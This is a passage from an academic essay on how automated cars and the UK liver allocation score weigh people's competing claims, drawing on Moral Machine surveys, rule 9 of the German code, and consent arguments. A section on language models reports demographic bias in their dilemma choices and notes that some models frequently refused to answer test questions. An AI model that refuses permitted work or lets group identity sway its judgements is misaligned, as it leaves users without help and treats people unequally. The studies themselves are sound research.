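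The profiles also involve very little comparison of harms. Suppose one manoeuvre would cause a child on foot a harm of 2, and the only alternative would cause an adult passenger a harm of 7, in a crash just below the threshold. The altruist profile protects the child because she has the higher valence, although the passenger would be harmed much more. In the severe version of the street case, it protects the passengers whether or not the pedestrian would be hurt more. According to Evans and colleagues, the strongest claim can decide the outcome when road users have the same valence, but even then the moral profile affects how the car treats passengers and outsiders.

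The 2023 sum departs further from the original restrictions. Evans and colleagues can fairly reply that they meant only to offer a framework that could hold different moral positions, not to settle what morality requires. But this makes the theory's connection with competing claims optional. Whatever she calls the harms, a designer who sets every weight to 1 and minimises the sum has built an ordinary harm-minimising car.

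The largest-harm rule with equal weights comes closest to Nagel's pairwise comparison, although it still uses a single number for each vehicle. This rule is a good starting point for designing a car that decides by competing claims, and the two profiles are better used as illustrations of how a threshold works.

### What has been tested

None of the three publications reports a trial with a real car. The 2020 article uses a simplified model of a car's motion to calculate the two versions of the street case, with fixed probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 that were assumed rather than measured. The 2023 chapter reports no experiment. Gros, Kester and colleagues say in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* that ethical frameworks for automated vehicles have mostly remained conceptual, without empirical work to put them into operation.

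De Moura and colleagues ran their earlier rules in the driving simulator Webots, but they had to create the dilemma artificially by moving the oncoming vehicle in a single time step. The car hit a pedestrian under all three rules, at 4 metres per second under the Rawlsian rule, 3.1 under the utilitarian and 4.5 under the egalitarian. These speeds were too low to test how the model handles pedestrians' greater vulnerability, so the researchers set the vulnerability constant to 1 for everyone.

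In one of their tests of ordinary driving, the software planned four steps ahead, began to steer around the pedestrians, then reached a critical situation and hit a wall. When it planned five steps ahead, it found a way through. The harm had seemed unavoidable only because the software did not plan far enough ahead. The extra step raised the total calculation time from 60.1 seconds to 802.4, far too long for a moving car. To reduce it, de Moura and colleagues propose searching only the most likely future states.

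Public acceptance is also untested, although it is the reason for using valences. The plan for de Moura's doctorate, EDITE de Paris' *Governing Automated Vehicle Behavior*, included a simulator for studying human reactions to different ethical approaches. But none of the three publications reports asking people whether they would accept a car that protects a child at 7.5 metres per second but hits her at 15.

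## Deciding which personal features may count

The Ethical Valence Theory doesn't settle which features may raise or lower a person's valence. Its illustrative ranking uses age, but age can also affect a car's decision even if the car assigns no valences. A feature may matter because it is evidence of how serious someone's injuries would be, because it shows whether she is responsible for the danger, or only because the public would rather spare people who have it.

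Whether a feature strengthens or weakens someone's claim can depend on why it is counted. Evans and colleagues point out that older people are more likely to be injured or killed in a collision. If age counts as evidence of likely injury, it therefore strengthens an older pedestrian's claim. If it counts because of social preferences, it weakens her claim where people would rather spare the young and strengthens it in cultures that give the old a higher standing. Age affects responsibility mainly for small children. A four-year-old who chases a ball into the road could not have known the danger, so on Kauppinen's account she keeps her full claim.

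A designer who uses age without saying why may also count it twice. The illustrative ranking puts pedestrians over 65 above younger adults, partly because people want to protect the vulnerable. If the injury estimate already accounts for frailty, ranking these pedestrians higher counts it again.

### The motorcyclist's helmet

Noah Goodall, who writes on the ethics of automated vehicles, describes a case in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the helmet counts as evidence of how badly each rider would be injured, the car hits the rider wearing it, which might give riders a reason not to wear helmets.

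Leben replies that such dilemmas are extremely rare, which would make the incentive to ride without a helmet weak. To use invented figures, if a helmet lowered a rider's annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000 and the rule raised it by 1 in 10 million, going without the helmet would add a thousand times as much risk as it removed. But the incentive would be stronger if cars applied the rule in ordinary traffic, for example by leaving more room around riders without helmets, because riders would see the benefit on every trip.

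The car could instead hit the rider without a helmet. Evans and colleagues object that this would seem to punish people for not following the law. It also applies the idea of responsibility too broadly, since riding without a helmet does not help create the emergency and only makes the rider's own injuries worse.

A possible compromise is to disregard harm that results from a person's own choice. Suppose a crash would cause a harm of 60 to a rider with a helmet and 90 to a rider without one. The software could score both at 60, because the extra 30 results from the second rider's choice. Their claims would then be equal, and the car could choose between them at random. The helmet would no longer count against the rider who wore it, but the car would cause the worse injury half the time.

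Evans and colleagues think it might be wise to ignore whether someone is wearing a helmet, despite the clear effect of helmets on injuries. They add that the question could be treated in surveys as one of public acceptability, which would make it a matter of social preference.

### The Moral Machine and its critics

The best-known evidence about such preferences comes from the Moral Machine, an online game about unavoidable accidents. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each session, players saw 13 accidents and clicked on which of two outcomes they preferred for each. The accidents varied nine factors: species, number of characters, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car swerved.

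For each factor, the researchers estimated how much it changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over all the other factors. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The gap for age was 49 percentage points, so players spared the young about three times out of four when choosing between young and old. Players had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status. When the researchers ranked individual characters, criminals came below dogs.

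The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in a group of Latin American countries and some with French influence. Opinion about responsibility also varied, as players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally. The players were self-selected. Awad and colleagues did not think that public preferences should necessarily decide policy, but they warned of a strong backlash if a car killed a child.

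In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the game gave players no way to ask for equal treatment. They put simpler versions of the questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to choose which group a car should save, and 87.7 per cent chose women over men. Others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally, and 97.9 per cent did. In another study, when asked which car they would rather allow on the road, 89.9 per cent preferred one that ignored personal features to one that used them.

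Awad and colleagues argued in a published reply that the wording made equality look attractive. Two of the options mentioned killing but the equal one did not, although it could have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also had data from 585,531 players who set sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness and status, but not for age. Each slider started at an estimate of the player's own preference, which may have influenced the answers.

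The two teams therefore disagree less than it seems, and mainly about age. When given the option, most people choose to have cars ignore gender, fitness and status. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, found the same pattern among 102 participants. They argue that a car that ignores personal features still needs a rule for deciding, so they paired the impartial option with one of three: stay on course, choose at random or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose the impartial option about 90 per cent of the time for gender and 74 per cent for status, but only 41 per cent for age. Staying on course was the most popular rule, at 76 per cent, followed by random choice at 67 and alternation at 61.

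Support for impartiality about age was 77 per cent in Bigman and Gray's first study, where the option was worded "treat equally". It was 61 per cent in their second, where the option spelled out that the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features. Paulo and colleagues caution that such different questions are hard to compare, but the fall suggests that some people like equal treatment of young and old more in the abstract than when they have to picture the result.

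Opinions about conduct may vary less. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* describes a 2025 study in which 274 people with advanced philosophy degrees judged everyday driving decisions. The driver's character, obedience to traffic rules and the outcome all affected their judgements, whether they leaned towards utilitarianism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics. But they were judging drivers, so the study doesn't show that a careless pedestrian should lose protection.

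### How language models choose

Researchers have also given these dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 scenarios each and compared their preferences on the nine factors with those of the human players. Larger models' preferences were closer to the players', but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21 per cent.

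Takemoto treats a smaller distance from the players' preferences as better moral judgement. This measure is questionable because those preferences include favouring women, fit people and people of high status. A model that ignored sex, fitness and status would score worse than an otherwise identical model that copied the players. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) reject using dilemmas as a benchmark for ethics. Philosophers designed dilemmas to expose conflicts between theories and intuitions, not to supply correct answers. Researchers who score models on them should say whose values they are measuring.

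Other results suggest that designers should not let a language model weigh claims unchecked. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 decided in favour of Hispanic people in 9.7 per cent of the dilemmas that stated no consequences, and against them in 25.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided in favour of Muslims in 15.2 per cent and against them in 7.9 per cent. The smaller Gemma-2-9B-IT showed no effect for any group.

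*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' decisions with and without information about race and gender. The average shift for GPT-4.1, an older model, was 3.85 logits (a logarithmic measure of odds), enough to move a 50 per cent chance of saying yes to 98 per cent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was 1.34 logits, enough to move a 50 per cent chance to 79 per cent.

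Models also handle ties badly. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that they rarely choose a coin flip between patients, even when it is a listed option, whereas people often hesitate. A method that treats equal claims as equal needs software that can recognise a tie. In initial tests for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), some models frequently refused to answer.

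### What the German rules leave

Rule 9 of the German ethics commission's 2017 code forbids "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)", as quoted by Evans and colleagues. The German road traffic statute also bans weighting lives by personal features. According to Awad and colleagues, rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. The code also protects people who had no part in creating the risk, much as Hübner and White's account does.

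Rule 9 excludes age, which reduces the illustrative ranking from six ranks to two, pedestrians and passengers. Evans and colleagues think the rule might still allow categories based on type of road user or on vulnerability. The case for allowing road-user type is good, because being on foot is a circumstance that can change, as it does when a passenger gets out of the car.

Vulnerability is harder, because the word covers both lacking a vehicle's protection and having fragile bones, which are part of someone's physical constitution. On a strict reading, the rule lets software use separate injury curves for pedestrians and passengers, but not adjust a pedestrian's curve for her age. The software would then underestimate the claim of a frail 80-year-old. On a looser reading, the rule forbids valuing people differently but allows accurate forecasts of their injuries. The looser reading fits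 competing claims better, but the words "any distinction" favour the strict one.

| Feature | Evidence of injury? | Ground of responsibility? | Under rule 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | Mainly excuses small children | Excluded by name |
| Social status | No | No | Probably excluded |
| Wearing a helmet | Yes | Only for the rider's own extra injury | Not named |
| Crossing against a signal | No | Often | Not named |
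| Being on foot or in a car | Yes | Slightly, for car users | Probably allowed |

Even a permitted feature may not deserve extra weight. Suppose a pedestrian faces a harm of 40 and a passenger a harm of 50, and both figures already account for the car's protection. Multiplying the pedestrian's harm by 1.5 raises it to 60, so the car protects the pedestrian, who has less to lose. A designer might defend the multiplier with Kauppinen's argument that the passenger chose to travel by car. In that case, she should enter the adjustment as a discount for responsibility, so that passengers can see and dispute it.

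### Filtering public opinion

The most serious objection to weights based on surveys is that they turn prejudice into policy. *Machine Ethics* compares such weights to a school curriculum that teaches children to imitate the majority, which most parents would reject. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if a game forced players to choose between Black and white people. The results might show racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars. Awad and colleagues partly agree. They say players' choices may show an implicit bias against people of low status, and that players would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

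The objection is even stronger within a competing-claims model, because a preference about strangers is not a claim. Someone who would rather a car hit a homeless man than an executive loses nothing if it hits the executive instead. Under the individualist restriction, she has no complaint to weigh against the homeless man's. His complaint concerns more than his injuries, since a rule that follows her preference treats his life as worth less than the executive's.

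Defenders of surveys reply that principles can filter the results. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, describes a method from Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane that removes biased preferences, then looks for policies that both the remaining "laundered preferences" and established moral theories support. *Goodness behind a wheel* reports that several writers favour such hybrid methods, which combine ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement.

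*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* used the answers of 51,122 Moral Machine players but left out gender, fitness and social status, because the moral theories it was testing draw no distinctions based on them. It kept age. The German commission, starting from different principles, excluded age as well. Filtering features by principle therefore removes the crudest prejudices, but the choice of principles determines which features remain, and someone has to defend that choice without appealing to the survey.

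Counting age can be defended without relying on surveys. A child who dies usually loses more years of life than an old man, and because that loss is her own, she could cite it as a complaint. But the same reasoning would weaken the claim of a young woman with a terminal illness and rank a 40-year-old above a 50-year-old. Few people would want a car to make those distinctions. Hölzer also reports that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or status, so it seems better to leave all three out of the weights.

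Surveys would still be useful for choosing between rules that ignore personal features. If two claims are equal, for instance, staying on course and drawing lots may both be morally permissible, and the public's preference for staying on course would be a reasonable basis for choosing between them.

### Changing one feature at a time

Designers can test whether a feature has more influence than they intended:

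1. Record the predicted injury to each person in a dilemma, their positions and conduct, and the car's choice.
2. Change one feature of one person, such as her age, and hold everything else fixed, including her predicted injury.
3. Run the software again, several times if its answers vary.
4. If the choice changes, find out why, then justify the feature's influence or remove it.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) uses this method to audit language models that sort emergency patients by urgency. It changes a patient's gender and first name but keeps the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies. It leaves out cases where the swap would make no medical sense, such as pregnancy. Further runs change only the gender or only the name, which helps show whether the model responds to one or the other. A vehicle test could similarly separate the effect of age from the effect of its visible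 signs, such as a walking stick.

The Ethical Valence Theory's egoist profile, which protects the car's passengers unless someone with a higher valence faces a severe risk, fails the check. In the street case at 15 metres per second, the young pedestrian outranks the passengers, so the car hits the wall. An adult in her place who would suffer exactly the same injury ranks below the passengers, because one of them is young, so the car hits the adult. The altruist profile makes the same choice for both pedestrians at either speed, so a designer who tested only that profile would miss the effect of age.

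The positions of the groups can hide whether a personal feature affects a model's choice. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes a Moral Machine prompt in which a car with failed brakes can continue into a man, a male executive, a male doctor and a boy, or swerve into their female counterparts. A model that chooses to continue might be favouring women or avoiding a swerve. Swapping the two groups distinguishes these explanations. If the model still continues, it is probably avoiding the swerve, but if it now swerves, it is sparing the women again.

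Designers should test judgements of responsibility in the same way, varying the personal features of everyone involved. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) examined four models on 11,270 conflicts. Changing gender altered only a minority of verdicts, but the changes consistently favoured women. The other party's gender had a larger effect than the gender of the person the model was judging. If a machine gives less weight to a person's claim because they behaved carelessly, the size of that reduction could therefore depend on the gender of the others involved.

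Holding the predicted injury fixed tests only how the software weighs claims. A second run should let the software recalculate the injury after each swap, to show how much the feature affects the decision by changing the forecast. Neither run tests the sensors. Hölzer notes that children are harder to detect because they are small, so a car could pass every swap test and still brake later for a child than for an adult. To check for this, testers would need to place child-sized and adult-sized dummies at the same distances and compare when the car first detects each one.

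## A deployed case: allocating donor livers by score

Since 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donor organs in the United Kingdom, has used a computed score to choose who is offered many of the country's donated livers. A liver usually goes to one person, so every offer leaves others waiting. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025), 927 adults joined the list for a non-emergency transplant in the year to March 2024. Within a year of joining, 569 had received a liver, and 75 had died or left the list because their condition had worsened.

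Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by area, and each centre gave priority to the patients it thought most in need. In 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant asked a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation comparing the existing system with allocation by need, by expected results after surgery, and by benefit, meaning the years of life a transplant would add. Allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the patients as a group the most years of life.

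### From donor to offer

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the current procedure. The score applies only to donors who died after brain-stem death. Livers from donors whose circulation had stopped still go to transplant centres, which choose the patient themselves. For an adult donor in the first group, the main steps are as follows:

1. Staff offer the liver to patients with special priority, such as those who will die very soon without one and those who also need a new heart, lung or intestine. If surgeons could split the liver, children and small adults come next.
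2. If nobody in these groups takes it, software chooses at random between two lists. There is a 90 per cent chance of selecting the main list, for people with chronic liver disease or the commonest liver cancer, and a 10 per cent chance of selecting a list for less common conditions called variant syndromes.
3. On the main list, the software leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms. It scores the others using 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor.
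4. Staff offer the liver to the patient with the highest score, subject to rules on blood group. If that patient's surgeons decline it, the next patient gets the offer.

The random choice resembles the proportional lottery discussed earlier, because the second list's share reflects how many patients join it. Over ninety months, excluding the first wave of Covid-19, the software sent 491 of 4,910 livers (10 per cent) to that list. If two patients on the main list have scores that are equal to five decimal places, the one with the lower registration number comes first, without a lottery.

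The number of people saved can matter when surgeons are able to split a liver. If a suitable child needs the smaller part, they must split it, even if an adult needs the whole organ. The rule puts the child first without comparing scores, but it also means one liver may save two people.

### What the score measures

The score is a difference between two predictions:

score = expected time alive in the next five years with this liver − expected time alive in the next five years without a transplant

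Suppose 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant and the deaths are spread evenly over that time. On average, 92.5 per cent are alive during the period, so the expected time alive is 0.925 × 5, or about 4.6 years. The score counts only those five years, so someone who would live for another forty still counts as living for five. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose five years because their data went no further. The limit has a large effect on who gets a liver, but the published policy describes the score as a difference in expected survival and does not mention the limit.

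Treated as a claims model, the scheme measures each patient's claim by how much life the liver would add over the next five years, and gives the liver to the patient with the strongest claim. Narayanan and colleagues object that this kind of prediction builds in a utilitarian outlook. But when a liver can help only one person, the largest total gain is also the largest individual gain, so a utilitarian and someone who compares patients' claims in pairs would choose the same patient if they measured gains in the same way. For most offers, then, the important question is how to measure a claim.

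Two hypothetical patients show how much the measurement matters. A 30-year-old can expect to live 3.0 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, so her score is 1.6. A 65-year-old can expect to live 1.5 years without a transplant and 4.0 with one, so his score is 2.5 and he gets the liver. We can estimate the effect of a longer period by assuming that each patient's yearly risk of death stays constant.

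| Period counted | Years gained by the 30-year-old | Years gained by the 65-year-old | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.6 | 2.5 | 65-year-old |
| 10 years | 4.5 | 5.0 | 65-year-old |
| 15 years | 7.5 | 6.5 | 30-year-old |
| Whole life | 25.1 | 9.2 | 30-year-old |

Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting more and better data as one remedy. In this example, doubling the period to ten years would not change the result, and the younger patient would come first only if the period were about twelve years or more. Designers would need to have very long records or be willing to extrapolate from shorter ones.

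### Younger patients

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that counting only five years understates what younger people gain. Children have priority for small livers, but young adults compete with all other adults.

In modelling based on 1,808 patients assessed at the transplant unit in Edinburgh, patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 were equally ill by the standard British measure of liver disease, but their median predictions were very different.

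| Median prediction over five years | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Score, in days | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups' predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days, so almost all of the gap in scores comes from how long each group would survive without one. Narayanan and colleagues make the same point about patients in general. Most groups can expect to live for about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so the score mostly reflects urgency, although it was designed to measure benefit.

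Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill" they were. The Edinburgh modelling supports a weaker claim, that many younger patients had to become extremely ill before an offer was likely, while some older patients could expect one before they were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. Patients compete for one liver after another. Losing one to someone with a stronger claim is easier to accept if you will get a later one, but a 30-year-old whose score stays at 1.6 may lose every time.

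The problem partly predates the scheme. The website agediscrimination.info noted in 2023 that younger patients had always waited longer, although the gap had widened. There is also a serious argument in the scheme's favour. After it began, allocation shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became equal across age groups, which could seem fair to anyone who thinks everyone on the list should have the same chance of surviving the wait. It would not seem fair to someone who counts the years of life lost, since a patient who dies at 30 usually loses far more years than one who dies at 65.

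The score uses age only to predict how long someone will survive. Nobody at NHS Blood and Transplant decided that older lives were worth more, and a rule against valuing people by age would not have prevented this result. Removing age from the score would help younger patients, but it would do so by making the predictions less accurate. Narayanan and colleagues prefer either better data or an explicit constraint on the ages of the people who receive livers. One advantage of a constraint is that its designers would have to defend the age distribution they wanted.

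### Patients with cancer

The original score also disadvantaged patients with liver cancer, which was harder to defend. If two patients were otherwise identical, the software predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant, which lowered that patient's score. Attia, Rowe and colleagues criticised this in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023). In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score, though transplant centres could still give them livers from the other kind of donor.

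Narayanan and colleagues trace the error to using separate statistical models, built from different data sources, for patients with and without cancer. Each model could look reasonable on its own, and the problem became visible only when someone changed the diagnosis of the same simulated patient, as in the tests that change one feature at a time. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of patients in the United States, uses one model for both groups, which avoids switching between models.

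Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) replied to the letter in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, the reply argued that young patients with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and that they do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify a low score for some of them, but it does not explain why a patient with cancer should have a longer predicted survival without treatment than an otherwise identical patient who does not have cancer.

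NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022, partly to correct this. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital, although the current policy still lists "inpatient status" among the 16 facts. Separately, it gave special priority to people with chronic liver disease who suddenly develop organ failure because of it. Royal Free London, a hospital trust, says that 70 per cent of them used to die within 28 days. In late 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant was still working on changes from a formal review meant to ensure that the scheme disadvantaged no patients.

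### Deaths on the waiting list

The main defence of the scheme is that fewer people died waiting. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), Allen, Taylor and colleagues found that deaths on the list fell significantly in the first two years and that patients survived longer after joining it. Survival after surgery did not worsen. The ninety-month review gives later figures for adults awaiting non-emergency transplants.

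| Year of joining the list (from 20 March) | Transplant within one year | Died or left the list because they got worse, within one year | The same, within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | not given |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 12% |
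| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 13% (first half of the year) |

The best result came in the first year, when the share of patients who received a transplant was also unusually high. The years since 2021 provide better evidence that the scheme chooses patients well, because fewer people received a transplant within a year than before the scheme, yet fewer died or got worse. But by two years, most of that advantage had disappeared. The scheme may be postponing some of these deaths, or patients who are still waiting may be dying or getting worse because there are too few transplants. The figures also include people who moved to the emergency list, some of whom may have received a liver there.

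Comparing the years before and after 2018 cannot isolate the effect of the score, because a national list replaced regional ones at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list and a better measure of urgency explain the improvement. Allen and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing the score on records that had not been used to build it. They simulated allocation by predicted survival without a transplant, by predicted survival after one, and by the difference between the two, and judged the difference best overall. However, they compared the options by total deaths and years of life, which do not show whether any group of patients had a legitimate complaint.

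### What Voorhoeve's account would count

The score measures how much a patient would gain from a transplant, but not how badly off they would be without one. Voorhoeve's test considers both and gives neither absolute priority. Suppose a liver would raise one patient's expected survival over five years from 0.5 years to 2.5, and another's from 2.5 to 4.5. Both score 2.0, but on Voorhoeve's account the first has the stronger claim because they would be worse off without the liver. In practice this difference is often small because most patients have similar prospects after a transplant, so those with the most to gain over five years are usually those who would die soonest without one.

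The period matters for both parts of Voorhoeve's account. Over five years, the 65-year-old in the invented pair has more to gain and would be worse off without the liver. Over a whole life, the 30-year-old has more to gain, and without a transplant she would probably die in her thirties, after about half as much life as the 65-year-old has already had. Voorhoeve's example of a strong claim is a young adult who will otherwise die but could "lead a full life in good health", and a five-year limit would leave out most of what makes that claim strong.

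Voorhoeve also measures gains in health-related well-being, while the score counts only time alive. A patient who would spend the next three years exhausted and in hospital gets the same credit for those years as one who could work and look after her children. Adding quality of life would bring the score closer to his account, but Narayanan and colleagues warn that such adjustments can give disabled people lower priority.

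Voorhoeve's cut-off for weak claims has little effect on liver allocation, because it matters only when claims can be added together, and most livers go to one person. It matters more when a health service funds many kinds of treatment at once. He cites Oregon's 1990 plans for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Officials recommended putting tooth capping ahead of treatment for terminal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective, and the public was outraged.

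### Withholding a liver and causing an injury

Even a perfect measure of patients' claims would not apply directly to a car's decisions. Voorhoeve limits his account to public action that relieves harms with natural causes. If the 30-year-old dies waiting, her liver disease kills her, and she would have been just as ill without the scheme, whereas a pedestrian on the pavement would have been safe if the car had not swerved into her. Many people think causing a death is much harder to justify than failing to prevent one, even when the person who dies loses the same amount.

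Under the allocation policy, too, a patient's claim to keep a liver becomes harder to override at each stage, although the number of years at stake may be the same. Suppose surgeons have accepted a liver for one patient but have not yet transplanted it, and a second patient suddenly needs one to survive the next few days. The second patient's hospital may ask for the liver. But once the first patient knows about the offer, nobody should withdraw it unless the surgeons on both sides agree. After the operation, no hospital could take the liver back, even if the second patient's claim was much stronger.

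One could object that a health service does more than stand by. It controls the supply of livers, writes the rules and has a duty of care to everyone on the list, so a patient it passes over cannot easily get a liver elsewhere. She therefore has a right to fair consideration, and a strong complaint if the score underestimates her claim. But she has no right to a particular donor's liver, whereas the pedestrian already has a right not to be run over.

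A score like this one is therefore a better model for an automated ambulance that can reach only one of two patients than for a car that might swerve. An ambulance that goes to the patient who would gain more withholds help from the other, but a car that swerves to spare a 30-year-old in the road may kill a 65-year-old on the pavement. The extra years she would gain are not enough to show that killing him is permissible.

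## Consent and justification to the people harmed

The 65-year-old on the pavement would have a much weaker complaint if he had agreed beforehand to the rule under which he was killed. Whether he did depends on what counts as consent. Someone gives actual consent when she knows what a rule involves and says yes to it, as a patient does before an operation. She gives tacit consent when she does something that people reasonably take as agreement, such as boarding a bus after reading the conditions posted at the door. Hypothetical consent is the agreement she would give under stated conditions, for example if she did not know whether the rule would help or harm her.

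A passenger can give actual consent if the manufacturer explains to her in plain language, before the journey, when the car would sacrifice her. Ticking a box under long terms and conditions would not be enough. Someone who accepts a lift or hails a driverless taxi usually knows nothing about the car's rule for such cases, so at most she tacitly consents to the ordinary dangers of traffic. Even a well-informed passenger can accept risks only for herself.

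Nobody asks pedestrians whether they consent to the risks of self-driving cars. John Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government's authority by travelling freely on its highways, and a manufacturer might similarly argue that anyone who walks beside a road consents to the risk. David Hume replied to arguments of this kind that a man who wakes up aboard a ship does not consent to the captain's rule by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Most people cannot reach a shop without crossing a road, so they have no real way of refusing either. Hübner and White add that someone on a pavement or in a café may gain nothing from self-driving cars and may object to motor traffic altogether.

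A young child cannot consent in either way. Her parents can consent for her, but we normally let parents accept serious risks for a child only when the child stands to benefit, as with surgery. A mother who chose a setting that would sacrifice her daughter to save ten strangers would be giving up a claim that belongs to her daughter.

Only hypothetical consent covers everyone who might be harmed. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract, because the fact that someone would have agreed to something does not bind them to it. Hypothetical consent can still be useful as a test, though the result depends on the conditions under which people are imagined to agree. If they would accept a rule under fair conditions, their reasons for accepting it may show that the rule is fair.

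### Agreement without knowing your position

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller use such a test to defend cars that minimise total harm. In Hübner and White's account, the argument starts from the assumption that each owner chooses how her own car behaves in a crash. The figures below are invented annual risks of death per million owners.

| Your car's setting | Other cars minimise total harm | Other cars protect their own passengers |
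|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | 4 | 7 |
| Protect you | 3 | 6 |

Your risk is lower by 1 if your car protects you, whatever other owners do. Everyone else is in the same position, so everyone chooses protection and faces a risk of 6, although they would all face only 4 if every car minimised harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Owners who are willing to make sacrifices choose protection too, because they don't want selfish owners to take advantage of them. Even a selfish owner therefore has a reason to want one compulsory setting.

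Gogoll and Müller look for the best compulsory setting by assuming that nobody can predict her position in a future crash, so she should treat every position as equally likely. Her expected well-being is then the average across all positions. A self-interested person prefers the rule that gives the highest average, which in a crash means the least total harm. The economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning to derive a utilitarian rule for distributing goods. But for Harsanyi, ignoring one's own position was a moral requirement, whereas Gogoll and Müller treat the ignorance as a fact, which lets them argue from self-interest alone.

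Harm minimisation is not in everyone's self-interest. Imagine a car that will kill its three passengers unless it swerves and kills one person on the pavement. Someone equally likely to be any of the four has a one-in-four chance of dying if cars minimise harm, and a three-in-four chance if they must stay off the pavement. Someone who never rides in cars can only be the person on the pavement. She dies if the car minimises harm and lives if it must stay off the pavement, so self-interest gives her no reason to accept harm minimisation here. She also has no car to program, so she is not part of the car owners' prisoner's dilemma and has nothing to offer them in return for their restraint.

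Gogoll and Müller leave open whether harm to pedestrians counts or only harm to people in motorised traffic. Hübner and White reply that the argument gives no principled reason to exclude bystanders, since a person who might occupy any position might be a bystander. Gogoll and Müller could instead tell the woman who never rides to disregard that fact about herself. But then they would be imposing ignorance as a moral requirement, as Harsanyi did and Leben does with his thick veil, and they would owe her an explanation of why she should disregard the fact her objection rests on.

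### Letting owners choose

In 2017, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob", a dial that lets a car's user choose whether the car favours its passengers, favours other people or treats everyone alike. This comes closer to actual consent, but only for the person who sets the dial.

Suppose the dial multiplies the passenger's harm before the software compares claims, and the car must cause either a harm of 30 to the passenger or 50 to a pedestrian. At a setting of 1, the car spares the pedestrian. At any setting above 1.67, it hits the pedestrian, who loses 50 because a stranger preferred not to lose 30. A passenger who sets the dial below 1 gives up part of her own claim, which she is entitled to do, but setting it above 1 reduces the relative weight of someone else's. This supports Nyholm's compromise, in which owners may be more altruistic than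 the common rule but not less, with the further condition that an owner cannot give up the claims of other passengers, such as a child in the back seat.

There is some evidence of how people would set a car to weigh its passenger's life against pedestrians' lives, if they could choose. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of people in the United States. In one survey of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, of 451 people, only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved, so respondents were not comparing people only in pairs.

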